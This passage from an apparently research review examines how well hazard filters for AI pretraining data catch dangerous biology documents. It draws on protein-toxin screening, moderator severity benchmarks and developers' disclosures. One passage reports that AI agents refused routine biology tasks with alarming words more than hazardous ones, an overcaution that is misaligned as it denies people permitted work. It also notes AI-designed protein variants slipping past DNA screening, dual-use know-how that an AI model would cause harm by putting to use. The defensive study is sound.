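In Hasan's tests on unfamiliar families of toxins, a screen that relied on similarity to known toxins had to flag every harmless protein to keep misses within the limit. Hasan then added two signals based on each protein's entry in a public database, which gives its name, source organism, keywords and function. For one signal, a panel of five language models read the entry and estimated how hazardous the protein was. For the other, a language model converted the entry into a list of numbers, and the screen measured how close these were to the numbers for known toxins. The averages over ten tests, each with a different family left out, were:

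| Signals used | Hazards missed | Harmless proteins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to known toxins | 0% | 100% |
| Panel of language models | 0% | 1.75% |
| Closeness of the database entry | 0.45% | 6.85% |
| Panel and closeness | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0.5% |

If hazard filters behave the same way, a blocklist will do badly on subjects its source papers did not cover, and a classifier based on meaning will do better. The order of the stages would then matter a great deal, because the classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline can't recover a document that the blocklist missed. Hasan's combined screen adds the signals together, so a strong score from the panel can flag a protein that resembles nothing on the list. Chen and colleagues run their classifier on every document, which avoids the problem.

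The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The ten tests contained 138 hazards in total, and the smallest had only five, too few for a perfect score to mean much. The database's keywords also supplied both the hazard labels and part of the text that the panel read. If the keyword for toxins remained in the entries, the models could have read the answer there, which they couldn't do with hazardous web documents because those have no such labels.

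An unfamiliar hazard is also not necessarily a severe one. Hasan's tests show how list-based screening handles toxins from a new family, but the new families were not chosen for being more dangerous than the old ones. For a hazard filter, the closest equivalent to a new toxin family would be a new subject rather than a protocol on a familiar one.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring severity. The researchers used AI design software to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins and ran them through the screening tools that DNA companies use. The tools did not detect the altered versions reliably and missed thousands of them. The researchers then helped to update the tools, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work like the originals. GlobalSpec,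 an engineering news site, reports that the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences.

The 97 per cent is in effect a tier recall, because it covers only the cases most likely to be harmful. It does not show whether those cases were harder to catch than others, and they may well have been easier. A protein that has changed less is more likely both to keep its function and to match the original on a list, so the more dangerous proteins would tend to be easier to detect. Protocols have no such link, because a dangerous protocol can closely resemble a harmless one and still work.

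The altered proteins were also only computer predictions, so nobody could be sure which would function. Several of the same researchers have since studied that question in the laboratory (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*). The proteins were designed to test the tools, whereas most people who put documents on the web don't think about pretraining filters.

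### When severe cases are easier to catch

Chatbot developers use classifiers called moderators to check users' requests and the chatbot's answers. Some researchers have tested moderators on cases sorted by severity, the kind of test hazard filters lack.

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels of severity for harmful answers on 11 topics, from weapons to privacy. For privacy, an answer is at level 1 if it only discusses a violation, level 2 if it gives general instructions, level 3 if it gives detailed instructions, and level 4 if someone could act on the instructions immediately. These levels resemble the tiers a developer might use for news stories, reviews and protocols. Experts checked and labelled all 988 examples in the test set.

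Yin and colleagues found that existing moderators struggled more with the less severe answers. Critics of ordinary recall fear the opposite. If hazard filters behaved like these moderators, their misses would be mostly general discussion.

How far the finding applies to protocols depends on what makes an answer severe. Yin and colleagues considered how much instruction an answer gives and whether it has malicious intent, endorses the harm, describes it graphically or targets a group of people. A moderator can recognise most of these from the wording. For example, an answer urging the reader to hurt someone is more severe and more obvious than one that discusses the subject with a warning. A laboratory protocol contains no such encouragement, and its tone is equally neutral whether or not the organism is dangerous. The moderator also sees the user's question, which may reveal the purpose of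 an answer that would look innocent alone.

Wintermute and colleagues' tests of AI agents support this distinction. Most of the agents refused routine biology tasks containing alarming words more often than hazardous tasks in ordinary language. A filter may therefore easily catch severe documents that look alarming but miss those that don't. Protocols seem more likely to be among the documents it misses, though no test of a pretraining filter has confirmed this.

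Yin and colleagues also found that a moderator's estimate of the probability that an answer was unsafe was only weakly correlated with the answer's severity. A hazard filter's scores may have the same limitation. If so, a developer could not assume that documents scoring 0.99 were more dangerous than those scoring 0.6, or that a stricter threshold would catch the worst of the remaining documents first. The developer would need a separate label for severity. Yin and colleagues trained their own moderator on examples with severity labels and on answers that a weaker moderator had missed, and it beat the best public alternative by 4.3 per cent on their test.

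The test results call for some caution because language models wrote the answers, and recall in the SITO audit varied with the model that wrote the cases. But the test shows that experts can label severity on a useful scale.

*FlexGuard* (2026) introduces a larger test, FlexBench, with 4,000 examples that people sorted into five tiers. Half are benign, and the rest are divided equally between low, moderate, high and extreme severity, with about 500 in each. That is enough to measure a recall of 90 per cent to within about 2.6 points either way. Testers can also choose a strictness setting, which determines which tiers count as harmful. A test of a hazard filter could use the same design, with one setting that counts all hazardous documents and another that counts only protocols.

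### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford say that most leading AI companies use some basic data filtering for safety. Few describe it in enough detail for an outsider to judge what it misses.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models released up to 2024. Some early developers published both their filters and the filtered data, but developers have since tended to disclose neither. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mention no strategy for removing harmful content. Others give only a sentence or two. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, refers to "heuristics and model-based classifiers" that remove harmful or low-quality text.

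The survey covered toxic and discriminatory content, using search terms such as "toxic", "bias" and "hate". It is good evidence that developers have become less open about filtering in general, but it could have missed a figure for recall on biological hazards.

The same study shows that outsiders can measure how a filter treats different groups when its rules are public. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples of web text and counted what each removed. One list of offensive words removed 4.2 per cent of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3 per cent of those that named Western men. Average removal rates had concealed this difference, much as overall recall does in hidden stratification. Measuring recall by severity would take the same kind of count, with hazardous documents in place of sentences that name people.

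*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that model cards often omit how much data developers removed when filtering for hazardous knowledge, which makes it hard to explain why filters succeed or fail. Filtering reduced knowledge of biological risks in experiments by Chen and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues, but an OpenAI study found it ineffective for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. The filter might have missed the important documents, or the model might have inferred the hazardous knowledge from harmless ones. Measuring recall for each tier would help to distinguish these explanations.

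O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford describe their filters in the most detail, but none of them reports recall by severity. A company may have published such a figure in a system card or model card that these studies do not cover. Companies have little obligation to do so. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management remains voluntary, although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

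A developer could publish its filter's recall for each tier without releasing any documents or blocklist terms. Outside researchers could also start without waiting for a company, by building and testing a similar filter for a harmless subject. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtering code and training data, which would help with this.
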